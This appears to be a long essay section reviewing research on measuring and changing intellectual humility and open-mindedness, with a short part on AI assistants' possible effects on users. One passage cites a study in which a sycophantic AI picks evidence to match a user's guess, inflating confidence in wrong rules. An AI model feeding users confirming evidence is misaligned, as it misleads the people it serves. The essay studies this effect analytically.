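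If that were generally true, friends would disagree with people who rated themselves as humble. Alfano and colleagues checked this by asking participants for the email addresses of people who knew them, and inviting those people to rate the participant on the same scale. Self-ratings and friends' ratings correlated 0.47 for modesty, 0.34 for open-mindedness, 0.29 for corrigibility and 0.28 for engagement. So higher scores don't indicate less humility, at least in this sample. But only 107 of the 1,402 people invited replied, providing ratings for 89 participants, and people whose friends answer such emails may be unusually agreeable.

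Self-ratings of personality traits usually correlate with other people's ratings at about 0.40 to 0.60, and three of the four facets fall below that range. Friends can't see private doubts, which would lower the agreement even if everyone knew themselves perfectly. Participants also rated themselves higher than their friends did, by about a third of a point out of seven on open-mindedness and slightly less on engagement, with no clear difference on modesty or corrigibility. Overall, this looks more like a noisy and somewhat inflated measure than a reversed one.

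People may also claim humility because it sounds good. Psychologists test for this with questionnaires that catch implausibly favourable self-descriptions, such as never having taken advantage of anyone. Leary's scale correlated at 0.03 with one of these questionnaires in its original validation. Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse found correlations of 0.22 in adults and 0.15 in students for their scale, so the wish to look good could account for 2 to 5 percent of the variation in its scores.

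Those figures are reassuring about people who exaggerate on purpose, but Victor believes what he says. The questionnaire that Alfano and colleagues used has a separate part, called self-deceptive enhancement, that measures inflated self-views people sincerely hold. Scores on it correlated 0.40 with corrigibility, 0.33 with open-mindedness, 0.30 with engagement and only 0.09 with modesty. Corrigibility also correlated 0.39 with self-esteem, and the researchers suggest that people may need some healthy self-esteem to be humble. That could well be right, since someone who feels secure has less to fear from being corrected. But we would see the same correlations if people with inflated opinions of themselves overestimated how well they take correction.

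### Asking indirectly

Defenders of the questionnaires usually point out that respondents aren't asked "Are you humble?" Alfano and colleagues deliberately avoided wording that would invite people to claim humility. An arrogant man might happily agree that he likes to be the smartest person in the room, or that only wimps admit to being confused, because he sees nothing wrong with either. Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse tried to use neutral language and reverse-scored half of their statements, so that agreeing with those lowers the score. One of these is that the respondent would rather rely on his own knowledge than turn to others for expertise, which an arrogant man might consider a strength.

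The peer ratings give this defence some support. Agreeing with four of the five statements in Alfano's modesty facet means admitting to vanity, and modesty had the closest match between self-ratings and friends' ratings and the weakest link to self-deception. The defence applies least to Leary's scale, because each of its six statements describes something most people would be pleased to say about themselves. The same is true of Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's statements about being open to revising one's views, which are the closest to AOT.

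Indirect statements can also lower the scores of people who judge their own abilities accurately. A good structural engineer may agree that her ideas are usually better than other people's because she is thinking of bridges, where this is true. She then loses points for overconfidence, although knowing what you are good at is compatible with knowing your limits.

Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse also argue for self-report on the grounds that only the person concerned can say whether disagreement feels like an attack. They recommend combining self-ratings with ratings by others and observations of behaviour.

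### What high scorers do

Alfano and colleagues tested their scale against a task in which people mark the names and concepts they recognise in a long list. Some of the entries don't exist, so anyone who marks them is over-claiming, which means claiming knowledge they can't have. People who scored higher on open-mindedness over-claimed less, with a correlation of −0.16. This facet explained 3 percent of the variation in over-claiming, on top of the 5 percent that six broad personality traits explained. The effect is small, but over-claiming less is a real behaviour that fits the definition of humility well. Corrigibility and engagement had almost no relation to over-claiming, and an earlier study that used Leary's scale found no relation either.

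In *The Validity of the General Intellectual Humility Scale*, Westbrook (2022) tested Leary's scale more stringently on 481 online participants. People who recognise that they may be wrong should hold fewer poorly grounded beliefs, and hold them less firmly. High scorers were at best slightly less likely to hold such beliefs, and no less likely to call them certainly true. They were also more prone to the "bias blind spot", the belief that one is less biased than other people. We would expect this result if some of the high scorers were like Victor.

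They may have been right that they were less biased than others. The link remained when Westbrook controlled for a measure of science intelligence, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. High scorers were more likely than others of the same political orientation to accept that humans are causing global warming, but liberals and conservatives were as divided among high scorers as among low scorers. AOT scores had a similar weakness, in that they hardly predicted who avoids myside bias.

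Other results are more favourable. Prike, Holloway and Ecker (2024), in *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight*, found that humbler people were better at telling true information from false. They weren't just more inclined to call everything false, which would have looked like humility. Leary's group found that high scorers were better at distinguishing strong arguments from weak ones, as Maria did when she asked how the researchers had chosen their comparison schools.

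Findings conflict on whether intellectual humility goes with self-knowledge. Prike and colleagues linked humility to better insight into one's own judgments, but Costello and colleagues reported in 2023 that humility questionnaires do not predict metacognitive skill, the ability to judge one's own thinking. The second result casts doubt on the questionnaires, because knowing when you might be wrong is close to the definition of intellectual humility. The scores do reflect something about how people handle evidence, but they are a poor basis for calling any particular person humble.

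### Humility in actual disagreements

Rudnev and colleagues think that general self-ratings would be a problem even for people who see themselves without bias. To say accurately how willing you are to change your mind, you would have to recall every time you met conflicting evidence, judge how you behaved each time, and average the results. Nobody can do this, so people probably give whatever answer sounds appropriate or rely on a few memorable episodes. Someone who takes advice about cooking every day but is stubborn about politics twice a year has to fit both into one number, and the politics may count for more than it should.

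An alternative is to ask people what they did in particular cases. Participants recall three recent differences of opinion with someone they know: one of their own choosing, one in which they were wrong and one in which they were right. For each, they describe when and where it happened and what they were thinking. They then answer six questions, such as whether they listened carefully to the other person, thought about that person's reasons, or considered their own opinion worth more. They answer yes or no and, if yes, say how much.

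The researchers developed this format through 30 interviews in rural Honduras, where people found numerical ratings difficult and were uncomfortable with the word "disagreement". They then tried it online with 357 English-speaking and 236 Spanish-speaking US residents, and in person with 2,567 adults in 136 Honduran villages.

Differences between people accounted for 26 percent of the variation in humility in the English-speaking sample, 19 percent in the Spanish-speaking one and 44 percent in Honduras. The rest was variation within the same person from one disagreement to another. (The paper reports this within-person share as 74 to 81 percent in every sample, but its 44 percent figure for Honduras implies 56 percent.) A person's humility in one disagreement only weakly predicted their humility in the next, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.32.

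People reported more humility when they had been wrong than when they had been right, and more towards their superiors than towards people of lower status. In Honduras, women reported less humility than men, but they had more often recalled disputes with people of lower status, such as their children. When the researchers accounted for the other person's status, the difference between women and men was no longer statistically significant.

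The size of the within-person share depends partly on the study's design. Asking people for one disagreement in which they were right and one in which they were wrong produces more varied behaviour than picking two of their disagreements at random. Asking for a case in which they were wrong also selects disagreements in which they eventually admitted it, which already shows some humility. Some people also agree with every statement, including those that indicate arrogance. The researchers corrected for this statistically. Without the correction, the Honduran answers showed no difference between being right and being wrong.

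The method still relies on self-report, and Victor may well remember listening carefully even if he didn't. Its scores were unrelated to social desirability (−0.01), which is encouraging, and correlated 0.28 with Leary's scale. But Rudnev and colleagues leave ratings by partners and observers to future research, so we don't yet know whether their method handles the humility paradox any better than Alfano's indirect statements do.

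### Detecting a change in humility

General humility scores are fairly stable. Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse gave their scale twice to 137 students, one month apart, and found a test-retest correlation of 0.75. For 40 adults tested three months apart, the correlation was 0.70, although with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.83. The separate facets were less stable, and the correlation for lack of overconfidence was only 0.46 over one month. Even on the full scale, which runs from 22 to 110, a student's score would have to change by about 12 points in a month to stand out from the usual fluctuation. Like the AOT scales, this scale is therefore better for measuring groups than individuals.

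When scores are stable over time, a lasting change in a group is easier to notice, but a real change can also go undetected. Suppose a woman starts listening properly to her brother's political opinions in March, after months of practice with an AI assistant. In June, she rates how she generally reacts to disagreement. She might honestly give the same rating as before, because she is still taking into account twenty years of other arguments.

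Topic-specific scores should change much more easily, since one conversation can change what a person knows about a topic. But they can change in the wrong direction. Someone who has barely read about gun control would be right to agree that her views on it rest on limited evidence. If she then spends a month going through the best studies on both sides with an assistant, she would be right to disagree, and her humility score would fall even though she did what an open-minded person should do. Another user's score might rise after his assistant gave him a confusing and unreliable account of the same studies. Researchers could get around this by asking about topics that users haven't discussed with the assistant, where a change would be more likely to reflect how they think.

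Rudnev's method could detect a change in how people behave in disagreements, but three disagreements are too few to describe one person. If a quarter of the variation lies between people, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.5, and it would take about a dozen to reach 0.8. The mix of disagreements people have may also change. A man who used to argue with his boss and now takes his questions to an assistant has fewer arguments with his boss to recall. If most of the remaining arguments are with his children, his score could drop even though he treats everyone as he did before.

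## Can open-mindedness be measured without asking people to describe themselves?

Researchers can give people evidence and score what they do with it. Ratings by friends also avoid self-description, but friends rarely see someone weigh an argument. A task requires people to show that they reconsider their opinions, so sincerely believing that they do is not enough.

Questionnaire scores can be almost unrelated to observed behaviour. In *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, observers coded how humbly people behaved in a group discussion, and the same people filled in Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's scale. The correlations between observed humility and the scale's four facets ran from −0.07 to 0.05. One discussion is a small sample of anyone's behaviour, but that doesn't fully explain the result. In Rudnev's data, a person's humility in one disagreement correlated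 with their humility in the next at roughly 0.25. If the same holds for discussions, a perfect measure of the disposition would still correlate at about 0.5 (the square root of 0.25) with behaviour in a single discussion. So the questionnaire, the coding or both missed much of what they were meant to measure.

### Saying what one would do

Situational judgment tests, which employers have long used to select staff, describe a situation and offer several ways to respond. Erceg, Vrhovnik and colleagues (2025), in *Development and initial validation of a situational judgment test*, built one to measure actively open-minded thinking (AOT). Psychology students in Zagreb wrote 61 scenarios. The researchers tried out 20 of them, kept 13 and later added three.

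In one scenario, the respondent has no symptoms, and a doctor mentions a potential health problem but says that a routine operation isn't necessary. Asking the doctor to explain why surgery is unnecessary earns 1 point. Asking about the problem and about other patients' experiences with and without the operation earns 2. Asking about the long-term outlook and the risks of not operating earns 3, because the respondent is looking for evidence against the conclusion a patient would like to be true. Other scenarios test how much information people gather before a big decision, and whether they become less confident when new evidence turns up. The overall score is the average, from 1 to 3.

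Among 379 Croatians, the 13-item version had an internal consistency of 0.68 (omega, interpreted much like Cronbach's alpha). For 71 people who retook it a month later, the test-retest correlation was 0.64. Baron's 11-item questionnaire scored higher on both, at 0.80 and 0.78. The four items about looking for opposing evidence, which is the core of AOT, had an internal consistency of only 0.39, although a longer set of seven reached 0.67 in a later sample. Erceg and colleagues regard modest reliability as a consequence of covering varied situations. For example, someone may investigate a job offer thoroughly but not look into a diagnosis at all.

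The test leaves more room for improvement than the questionnaire. The Croatians averaged 66 percent of the way up the test's scale, compared with 77 percent for the questionnaire. On the test's items about opposing evidence, they averaged only 48 percent.

The test's main weakness is that people still only say what they would do, so someone who has learned which answer sounds open-minded can choose it. Scores correlated with the questionnaire at about 0.4 in the Croatian samples and 0.27 among 173 Americans. The test was also worse at predicting how well people told true headlines from false ones, with a correlation of 0.29 compared with 0.39 for the questionnaire. When Erceg and colleagues put both into one statistical model, the test made no significant contribution of its own. They take this as a sign that the two measure the same disposition. That is reasonable, but a test that comes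 closer to behaviour ought to have added something. The most encouraging result concerns actual conduct. Managers' scores on three items of this kind correlated at 0.22 with how well subordinates thought their managers made decisions.

Some of the scoring also rewards gullibility. In another scenario, a wine lover has read that wine is good for the heart. A friend then tells them about an article on an internet portal, which reports research that any amount is harmful. The top-scoring answer is to become less certain and admit that the friend may well be right, so the gullible Tom would get full marks.

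### Choosing and rating arguments

A reading-choice task takes people some time, so it is harder to fake. Suppose a woman who favours rent caps sees the titles of ten articles, five on each side, and picks four to read. Her score is the share of her picks that oppose her view. Jarrett (2018), in *Something we could use a little more of*, describes research by Tenelle Porter and Karina Schumann that linked intellectual humility with openness to opposing views. A reading-choice task tries to observe that openness directly.

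When someone picks only four articles, each one changes the score by 25 percentage points, so researchers need many choices on several topics to learn much about one person. They also can't see why she made those choices. A campaigner may read her opponents only to rebut them, and someone who already knows the opposing case may have good reason to skip it.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites work by Leung and Urminsky on search terms that reflect what the searcher already suspects, such as "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects". The searchers don't notice the slant. Researchers could code the questions people type to an assistant for the same kind of slant, without setting them a task. But a one-sided question isn't always a sign of a closed mind, because looking for what your hypothesis predicts can be close to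 the most efficient strategy when the thing you are looking for is rare. For example, a mechanic who suspects an unusual fault does well to test for that fault.

Argument-rating tasks measure myside bias more directly. Researchers write arguments for and against rent caps and adjust them until neutral judges find the two sets equally strong. Participants then rate each argument from 1 to 7. An opponent of rent caps who rates the arguments on his side 5.5 on average and the others 4 has a myside bias of 1.5 points.

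Myside bias varies so much from issue to issue that the score is an unreliable measure of a person, and it is only weakly related to AOT scores. People can also dispute whether the arguments are equally strong. An economist might rate one of them low because she knows that its main statistic is wrong, and her low rating would count as bias.

People agree more easily on which of two arguments is stronger. Montez and Harwood (2025), in *Facilitating and Hindering Accurate Perceptions of Argument Strength*, gave 308 people strong and weak political arguments and found that those high in intellectual humility were better at telling them apart. This ability would be a useful outcome to measure in a study of AI users, because a person can't score well by praising or dismissing every argument.

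### Matching confidence to accuracy

Calibration is how well people's confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose Nadia answers 40 factual questions and says how sure she is of each answer. She is 90 percent sure of 20 answers and gets 14 right (70 percent). She is 60 percent sure of the other 20 and gets 12 right (60 percent). Her average confidence is 75 percent and her accuracy is 65 percent, so she is overconfident by 10 points. All of that overconfidence comes from the answers she was 90 percent sure of.

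Reliability depends heavily on the number of questions. Erceg and colleagues had people judge eight headlines as true or false and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. They divided the confidence rating by 7 and subtracted the share of correct answers. One lucky guess changes that score by 12.5 points, more than half the standard deviation across people, which was 22. The conversion is also rough, because "not at all confident" becomes 14 percent, while someone who guesses at random gets half of the headlines right on average.

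Overconfidence also correlated −0.85 with accuracy, so the score mostly reflected how many headlines people judged correctly. An assistant that taught its users more about current affairs would make them look less overconfident, even if their confidence never changed. Longer tests that check accuracy at each level of confidence, as in Nadia's case, reduce this problem but don't remove it.

Calibration covers only one part of AOT. Someone who reports 50 percent confidence on every true-or-false question and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated, even if they never looked anything up. We also learn little about how people treat evidence on abortion from finding that they are well calibrated about river lengths.

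### Scoring what people write

Researchers can also look for humility in what people have written for other purposes. In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three annotators labelled 350 comments from political forums on Reddit for four signs of humility, such as seeking new information, and three signs of arrogance, such as condescension. A comment was humble if it had more signs of humility than of arrogance, arrogant if it had more signs of arrogance, and neutral if it had neither.

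Even people found these labels hard to apply. The annotators' agreement averaged 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was only 0.22 for closed-minded absolutism. After they settled their differences, the researchers gave the definitions to GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, and compared its labels with the ones the annotators had agreed on. They used the F1 score, which for humble comments, for example, combines the share of comments labelled humble that really are humble with the share of humble comments the model finds. The average was 0.74, against 0.47 for random labels. By category, it was 0.80 for neutral comments, 0.66 for humble ones and 0.56 for arrogant ones. The model labelled about 40 percent of humble comments and about 40 percent of arrogant ones as neutral, but it confused humble and arrogant comments with each other less than 2 percent of the time.

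A classifier like this can score months of someone's writing without a questionnaire. But it scores how people express themselves, which may differ from how they think. Of the 91 signs of humility that the annotators marked, 54 were for acknowledging personal beliefs. A comment could qualify by stating an opinion in the first person without contempt, so "I think rent caps are a disaster" might count.

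How humbly people write also depends on the setting. D'Alonzo and colleagues followed 3,640 users who commented in both humbler and more arrogant forums, and found that the same people wrote more humbly in the humbler ones, a difference of roughly one comment in ten. A user who moved to a humbler forum could therefore appear to have become humbler when only the setting had changed.

The researchers then ran a randomized trial and analysed results from 355 people who discussed abortion, climate change or immigration with AI-generated characters. In one group, whenever someone submitted a comment that the classifier didn't label humble, GPT-4.1 suggested how to make it humbler. The participant could post the original, revise it or use the suggested text. The suggestions raised the humility of the posted comments by about 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to one neutral comment in four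 becoming humble. People's ratings of their own humility didn't change.

D'Alonzo and colleagues suggest that self-ratings may lag behind behaviour. A simpler explanation is that participants could post a language model's words, which the same classifier then scored. Humbler comments may well improve a forum for its readers, but they don't show that the writers thought differently. The researchers also kept the drafts, so a better test would be whether people's later drafts were humbler than their earlier ones before they received any suggestions on them. Many AI users write with an assistant's help, so any study of them should include writing from sessions without one.

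### Telling openness from gullibility

A task might separate open-mindedness from gullibility by comparing how people respond to strong and weak counterarguments. For example, Maria, Tom and Ruth all doubt that a later school start would help teenagers. Each rates the strength of this belief from 0 to 100, before and after reading a counterargument. The strong counterargument describes several well-run trials, while the weak one is an anecdote about somebody's nephew. The table shows how many points each person moves towards the other side.

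| | After the strong argument | After the weak argument | Difference | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 12 | 3 | 9 | Discrimination |
| Tom | 12 | 11 | 1 | Credulity |
| Ruth | 1 | 1 | 0 | Closure |

If researchers used only strong arguments, Maria and Tom would appear equally open-minded. The difference between the strong-argument and weak-argument shifts sets Maria apart, but it is almost the same for Tom and Ruth, so researchers should report both shifts as well. Suppose that after six months with an assistant, a group's average shift rises from 8 to 12 points for strong arguments and from 3 to 7 for weak ones. The difference is still 5 points, so the group has become easier to persuade but no better at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

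Each person should read the two arguments on different topics, with the topic of the strong argument chosen at random, because once one argument has changed someone's mind, a second on the same topic has less room to change it further. A small shift can also be reasonable. *Intellectual humility: from views of knowledge to views of people*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, points out that humble people who hear only one side may hold back because they expect that there are counterarguments they haven't heard.

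The difference is also less reliable than either shift. If each shift has a reliability of 0.6 and the two correlate at 0.4, the reliability of the difference is (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.33.

### How far a belief should move

Maria moved 12 points after reading about the trials, but perhaps she should have moved 30. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for updating beliefs, gives the right amount if we know how strong the evidence is.

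Suppose a bag contains either 80 percent red balls and 20 percent blue ones, or the reverse. Omar is 80 percent sure that the bag is mostly red, so his odds are 4 to 1. He then draws a blue ball, which is four times as likely if the bag is mostly blue (80 percent against 20). He should divide his odds by four, which makes them 1 to 1 and lowers his confidence to 50 percent.

Omar says 65 percent instead. To find out how much of the warranted change he made, we convert each probability to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

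- At 80 percent, the odds are 4 and the log-odds 1.39.
- At 65 percent, the odds are 1.86 and the log-odds 0.62.
- At 50 percent, the odds are 1 and the log-odds 0.

He moved 0.77 when he should have moved 1.39, which is about 55 percent of the warranted change.

Log-odds are useful here because the same evidence should shift everyone's log-odds by the same amount, wherever they start. Someone who was 98 percent sure should fall only to about 92 percent after drawing the blue ball. Measured in percentage points, he would look far more stubborn than Omar, even though he updated perfectly. The log-odds measure also detects gullibility, since a person who dropped from 80 to 20 percent would have made 200 percent of the warranted change.

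Researchers can do this only when they know the strength of the evidence, as they do with balls in a bag. They rarely know it for real topics. Suppose a new study finds that rent caps reduce building. Researchers would have to estimate how much more likely that finding is if rent caps do harm than if they don't, which depends on how good the data are and whether anyone would have published the opposite result. If the researchers say four times and Omar reasonably says twice, then by his own estimate he should fall from 80 percent to 67, and stopping at 65 would be slightly more than enough. His score of 55 percent could therefore reflect a closed mind or an honest disagreement about one study.

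The strength of evidence also depends on how it was selected. Batista and Griffiths used a game in which people try to discover the rule behind sets of three numbers, beginning with 2-4-6, and rate their confidence as an AI system shows them more sets. The experimenters chose the rule (all three numbers are even), so they knew who was right. Suppose a player guesses "even numbers that rise by two" and then sees 8-10-12. If the system had picked at random from the sets that fit the rule, this would be good evidence for the guess, because few such sets rise by two. If it picked 8-10-12 to match the guess, the player would have seen a match whether or not he was right, so his confidence shouldn't change. Batista and Griffiths prove that even a perfect Bayesian who doesn't know about the selection will grow more confident in a wrong rule. A user who discounts evidence from a sycophantic assistant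 may therefore look stubborn even though he is reasoning well.

For contested topics, comparing strong and weak arguments is usually more practical, because people only have to agree on which argument is better, not on how much better it is.

### What else a task picks up

Each of these behaviours may reflect something other than open-mindedness. People may read an opposing article because they are curious about everything, praise an opponent's argument to be polite, or concede a point in a debate because they hate conflict. An assistant that made its users more polite could raise several of their scores without affecting how they weigh evidence.

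The usual way to reduce the influence of other traits is to give people several different tasks and average the results. Curiosity affects which articles someone reads but should matter less for calibration, and politeness doesn't affect a bet on the colour of a ball. If scores on different tasks correlate at only 0.2, the average of five tasks has a reliability of about 0.56, and the average of ten about 0.71.

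Averaging scores across tasks reduces only the influences that differ between tasks. Politeness would raise ratings of opposing arguments, concessions in a debate and the humility of written comments, so a combined score from those three would still strongly reflect politeness. It helps to include tasks in which the unwanted influence cancels out, such as one that scores how much more people concede to strong arguments than to weak ones. A polite person who concedes a little to every argument would not score higher on that task.

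### Comparing groups with unreliable tasks

As with the questionnaires, researchers can still use unreliable tasks to compare the averages of large groups, because random errors mostly cancel out. Suppose the scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.3, and 400 people use an assistant while another 400 don't. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.7 points. A real effect of 2 points would be nearly three times as large, so the study would probably detect it. A perfectly reliable version of the task would need only about 120 people in each group to detect the effect equally well.

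A task can also have low reliability because people score alike on it. If almost everyone rates arguments for their own side about one point too high, the task can't rank them because they hardly differ. But if an assistant cut that bias to half a point in one group, comparing that group with the other would clearly show the drop, though not which users changed most.

Studying more people doesn't remove a classifier's systematic errors. If a classifier labels 40 percent of humble comments neutral, it will measure a real rise of 10 percentage points in humble comments as a rise of about 6. D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that such errors probably made their estimates too low. That is plausible for comments that people wrote themselves, but for comments that GPT-4.1 helped to write and then scored, the errors could just as well have made the estimates too high.

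## Can teaching or practice change these traits?

Psychologists were trying to make people more open-minded long before chatbots were widely used. Most of their treatments lasted minutes, though a few lasted weeks, and the researchers usually measured intellectual humility rather than actively open-minded thinking (AOT). Their results give a rough idea of how much change to expect from an AI assistant, which usually isn't trying to change anyone's disposition.

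### Minutes of reading or writing

In one of the quickest experiments, Tenelle Porter and Karina Schumann randomly assigned 104 students to read an article arguing either that people can develop their intelligence, a belief called a growth mindset, or that intelligence is fixed. Stevens (2018) reports in *Intellectual Humility and Openness to the Opposing View* that the growth-mindset readers rated themselves as humbler. They were also more likely to think that a classmate who disagreed with them had a respectable reason, such as the complexity of the topic. But nobody read a neutral article, so the difference could have arisen because the fixed-intelligence article made people more defensive.

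Another approach is to have people view an issue from a distance. *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* describes an experiment in which Kross and Grossmann asked people with polarized politics to think about a candidate they opposed becoming the next US president. Some imagined this from the perspective of an Icelander living in Iceland, and others from that of an American living in the US. Those who took the Icelandic perspective were humbler about what they knew and more willing to discuss politics with people from the other party.

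Simply confronting people with their limitations seems to work less well. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry, early attempts made people defensive, but more recent work suggests that showing people their mistakes can help if they can also affirm that it is okay to be wrong. The entry also mentions studies by Reis, Itzchakov and their colleagues, who tried to make people feel safer by having them think about how responsive someone close to them is.

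Self-affirmation is meant to lower people's defences in a similar way. *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate* describes an experiment with 303 participants. Some wrote for a few minutes about the value that mattered most to them, while the others wrote about why they liked or disliked certain drinks. Everyone then saw a presentation of arguments for keeping English tuition fees and debated them for 15 minutes in small groups that included an actor who resisted any consensus. Linguists scored participants' intellectual humility, adding points for engaging with what others said and subtracting points for using words like "obviously" or agreeing with everything.

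The people who had written about their values scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the control group. About 61 percent of them beat its average, compared with the 50 percent expected if the writing did nothing. The researchers didn't check whether the effect lasted beyond the debate.

The researchers also checked whether self-affirmation helped people tell strong arguments from weak ones. Participants rated eight arguments about tuition fees, four that had done well in a pilot study and four that had done badly. They rated the strong ones slightly higher, but the affirmation group distinguished them no better than the control group did. The researchers suggest that debating the arguments made everyone examine them closely, which left little for self-affirmation to add. That explanation doesn't quite fit, because participants gave these ratings before the debate began. Self-affirmation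 seems to have improved how people behaved in a disagreement, but there was no sign that it made them more like Maria, who responds to good evidence and ignores bad.

One well-known brief treatment, asking people to explain step by step how a policy would work, has replicated poorly. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach and colleagues found that many people who did this realised they understood the policy less well than they had thought, and then took more moderate positions on it. In 2021, Crawford and Ruscio published replications of these experiments with about 1,000 people. Explaining a policy again lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, but their positions stayed as extreme as before.

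An exercise lasting a few minutes can make people humbler about a topic without changing their opinions about it. They may still be open-minded, since the exercise gave them no new evidence. But a researcher would conclude that the exercise worked if they measured only humility, and that it did nothing if they measured only opinions.

### Weeks of practice

In *Training for Wisdom* (2021), Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues tried to turn distancing into a habit. Participants kept a diary of their social lives for four weeks. The treatment group wrote about themselves in the third person, so a man named Chris who had argued with his sister would write "Chris thinks" and "Chris feels". The comparison group wrote in the first person.

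A week before the diaries began and a week after they ended, everyone came to the laboratory and wrote about a recent conflict. Raters who didn't know which group each person was in scored these accounts from 1 to 5 on five themes, including intellectual humility and attention to other people's perspectives.

The 149 participants were mostly young Canadians, who wrote an average of nine diary entries that counted as training. Scores rose by 0.13 points in the third-person group and 0.02 in the first-person group, and this difference in growth was statistically significant. But the groups' scores after training did not differ significantly. The published statistics imply that the third-person group happened to start slightly lower and finished slightly higher, so roughly half of its apparent advantage came from its lower starting score.

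The second experiment was larger and gave a clearer result. For a week, 406 American and Canadian online workers kept a diary in the third person, in the first person or without any instructions about pronouns. Scores rose by 0.31 points in the third-person group, 0.16 in the first-person group and 0.13 in the group with no pronoun instructions. The smaller gains may come from keeping any diary, or from taking the writing test a second time.

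A day after the diaries ended, the third-person group scored higher than each of the other groups. The correlation between group and score was 0.08, which by the usual conversion is a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. The true effect on a person's average may be a little larger, because this figure is based on scores for single themes, which are noisier.

The training and the test were also very similar, since people practised by writing about their social lives, often about conflicts, and then wrote about a conflict. Someone could get better at writing about conflicts without reading the news any differently. Grossmann and colleagues surveyed the participants in the longer experiment again a month later, but the result they report is warmer feelings towards close others. The encyclopedia entry nevertheless says that this diary has more support than any other way of raising humility.

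The evidence of lasting change is better for an online course on talking across political divides, which has eight half-hour modules on subjects such as moral disagreement and listening. In a randomized trial, 341 members of an association of government finance officers either took the course over eight weeks or joined a waiting list. Among those who took it, scores on Leary's six-item humility scale rose by 0.37 standard deviations, and eight weeks later they were still 0.36 above their starting level. The waiting-list group showed no clear change.

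But that group took the same course during the second eight weeks, and its humility did not rise significantly then either. Only 43 of its 164 members completed the second survey, compared with 110 of 177 in the group that took the course first, and the analysis of humility included just 120 people. The course may have worked for both groups, with too few people left in the second to detect the effect. It is also possible that the people in the first group who kept answering surveys were the ones who had liked the course.

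A second trial randomly assigned ten college classes to take the course immediately or later. Humility rose by 0.17 standard deviations in the classes that took it immediately and fell by 0.07 in those that waited, a difference of 0.24. The analysis included 277 of the 775 students and didn't cover any time after the course ended. In both trials, the standard deviations come from models of change within people. This may make the effects look larger than they would if measured against the spread between people, as it did in Mahjabin and Baten's study.

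Results also depend on which part of humility researchers measure. Among thousands of people who took the course, with no randomized control group for comparison, agreement with statements like Leary's rose by 0.26 standard deviations. Their answers to questions from Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's scale about feeling attacked when others disagree hardly changed.

### Humility in the classroom

Meagher, Gunn and colleagues (2019), in *An Intellectually Humbling Experience*, followed students through six five-week introductory philosophy courses. Some classes began with a lesson on intellectual humility. The students' ratings of their own humility didn't change, but by the end, students who had the lesson rated their classmates as humbler. They also looked for compromise more than the other students did when writing about a cultural conflict.

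Perhaps the students did become humbler and the questionnaire didn't detect it. Students who learn what humility involves may start to judge themselves more strictly, so their scores stay the same while their behaviour improves. Psychologists call this a response shift. But the classmates who rated them had taken the same lesson, and may just have become quicker to notice humility in others. The result of the writing exercise is harder to dismiss, although seeking compromise is only loosely related to weighing evidence. With only six classes, a difference between teachers or groups of friends could also look like an effect of the lesson.

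The organisers of a week-long philosophy camp for teenagers in Texas report a clearer gain in intellectual humility. *The Development of Intellectual Humility* (Anderson, Holte and colleagues, 2021) presented preliminary results, and P4C Texas' *Selected Publications* summarises the data from 2016 to 2020. The gain went along with a growing fondness for philosophy, so philosophy may increase humility most in those who come to like it. But we would see the same pattern if teenagers who had enjoyed their week gave more favourable answers to everything. Comparing answers from the start and end of the camp also can't show whether the gain lasted or changed how the teenagers argued at home.

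Even if the gains were real, they might not carry over to adults. Brookings' *Developing intellectual humility in middle and high school students* suggests adolescence may be a prime time for developing humility, because teenagers are getting better at judging what they and others know. Musholt, Ronfard and colleagues (2026), in *Developing intellectual humility*, report that almost no research has tested ways to raise humility in children or adolescents, but they cite a study in which middle-school students became more openly humble over time when their teachers emphasised mastering the material. According to the programme for *Testing the Influence and Malleability of Intellectual Humility for Bridging Socio-Political Divides*, an APS session at a psychology convention in May 2026, Porter presented a new treatment based on values and norms as promoting adolescents' humility and open-mindedness.

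### Years of education

College lasts much longer than any of these treatments. In *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), Huber and Kuncel combined studies of how students change, including questionnaire studies of critical-thinking dispositions such as open-mindedness and the wish to find the truth. They estimated that students gain roughly half a standard deviation on these dispositions over a normal college career.

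That is more than any of the humility treatments achieved, but people also mature between 18 and 22. Suppose students gain 0.5 standard deviations in four years, and people of the same age who go straight to work gain 0.3. College would account for only 0.2, assuming the two groups would otherwise have developed alike. Dropouts can also distort the figure. If the least open-minded students leave early, the final-year average will be higher even if nobody has changed.

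These problems are smaller over a few weeks. The online course had no control group, but its gain of 0.26 was close to the 0.24 in the randomized trial with students. Without a control group, we can infer much less about the cause of a gain over several years, or even over several months that include an election.

Comparing people who have studied different subjects also doesn't show whether their studies changed them. *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* notes that researchers have often compared philosophers and philosophy students with everyone else. If the philosophers are more open-minded, it may just be because open-minded people choose philosophy.

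Studies with comparison groups show more modest effects from teaching. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Abrami and colleagues averaged 341 effects of teaching critical thinking and found a gain of about 0.30 standard deviations. Those effects were on tests of thinking skills, which are probably easier to teach than dispositions. The students in Perkins's experiment could already find arguments against their own side but didn't do it unprompted, and a course that improved the skill further might not have led them to use it unprompted.

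### Deliberate personality change

Treatment can change adult personality, which psychologists used to think was nearly fixed. Roberts and colleagues pooled 207 studies in 2017, most of them of psychotherapy and similar treatments. Traits changed by an average of 0.37 standard deviations over about 24 weeks, and the changes persisted after treatment ended. Emotional stability changed the most, while openness to experience, the broad trait closest to open-mindedness, changed much less.

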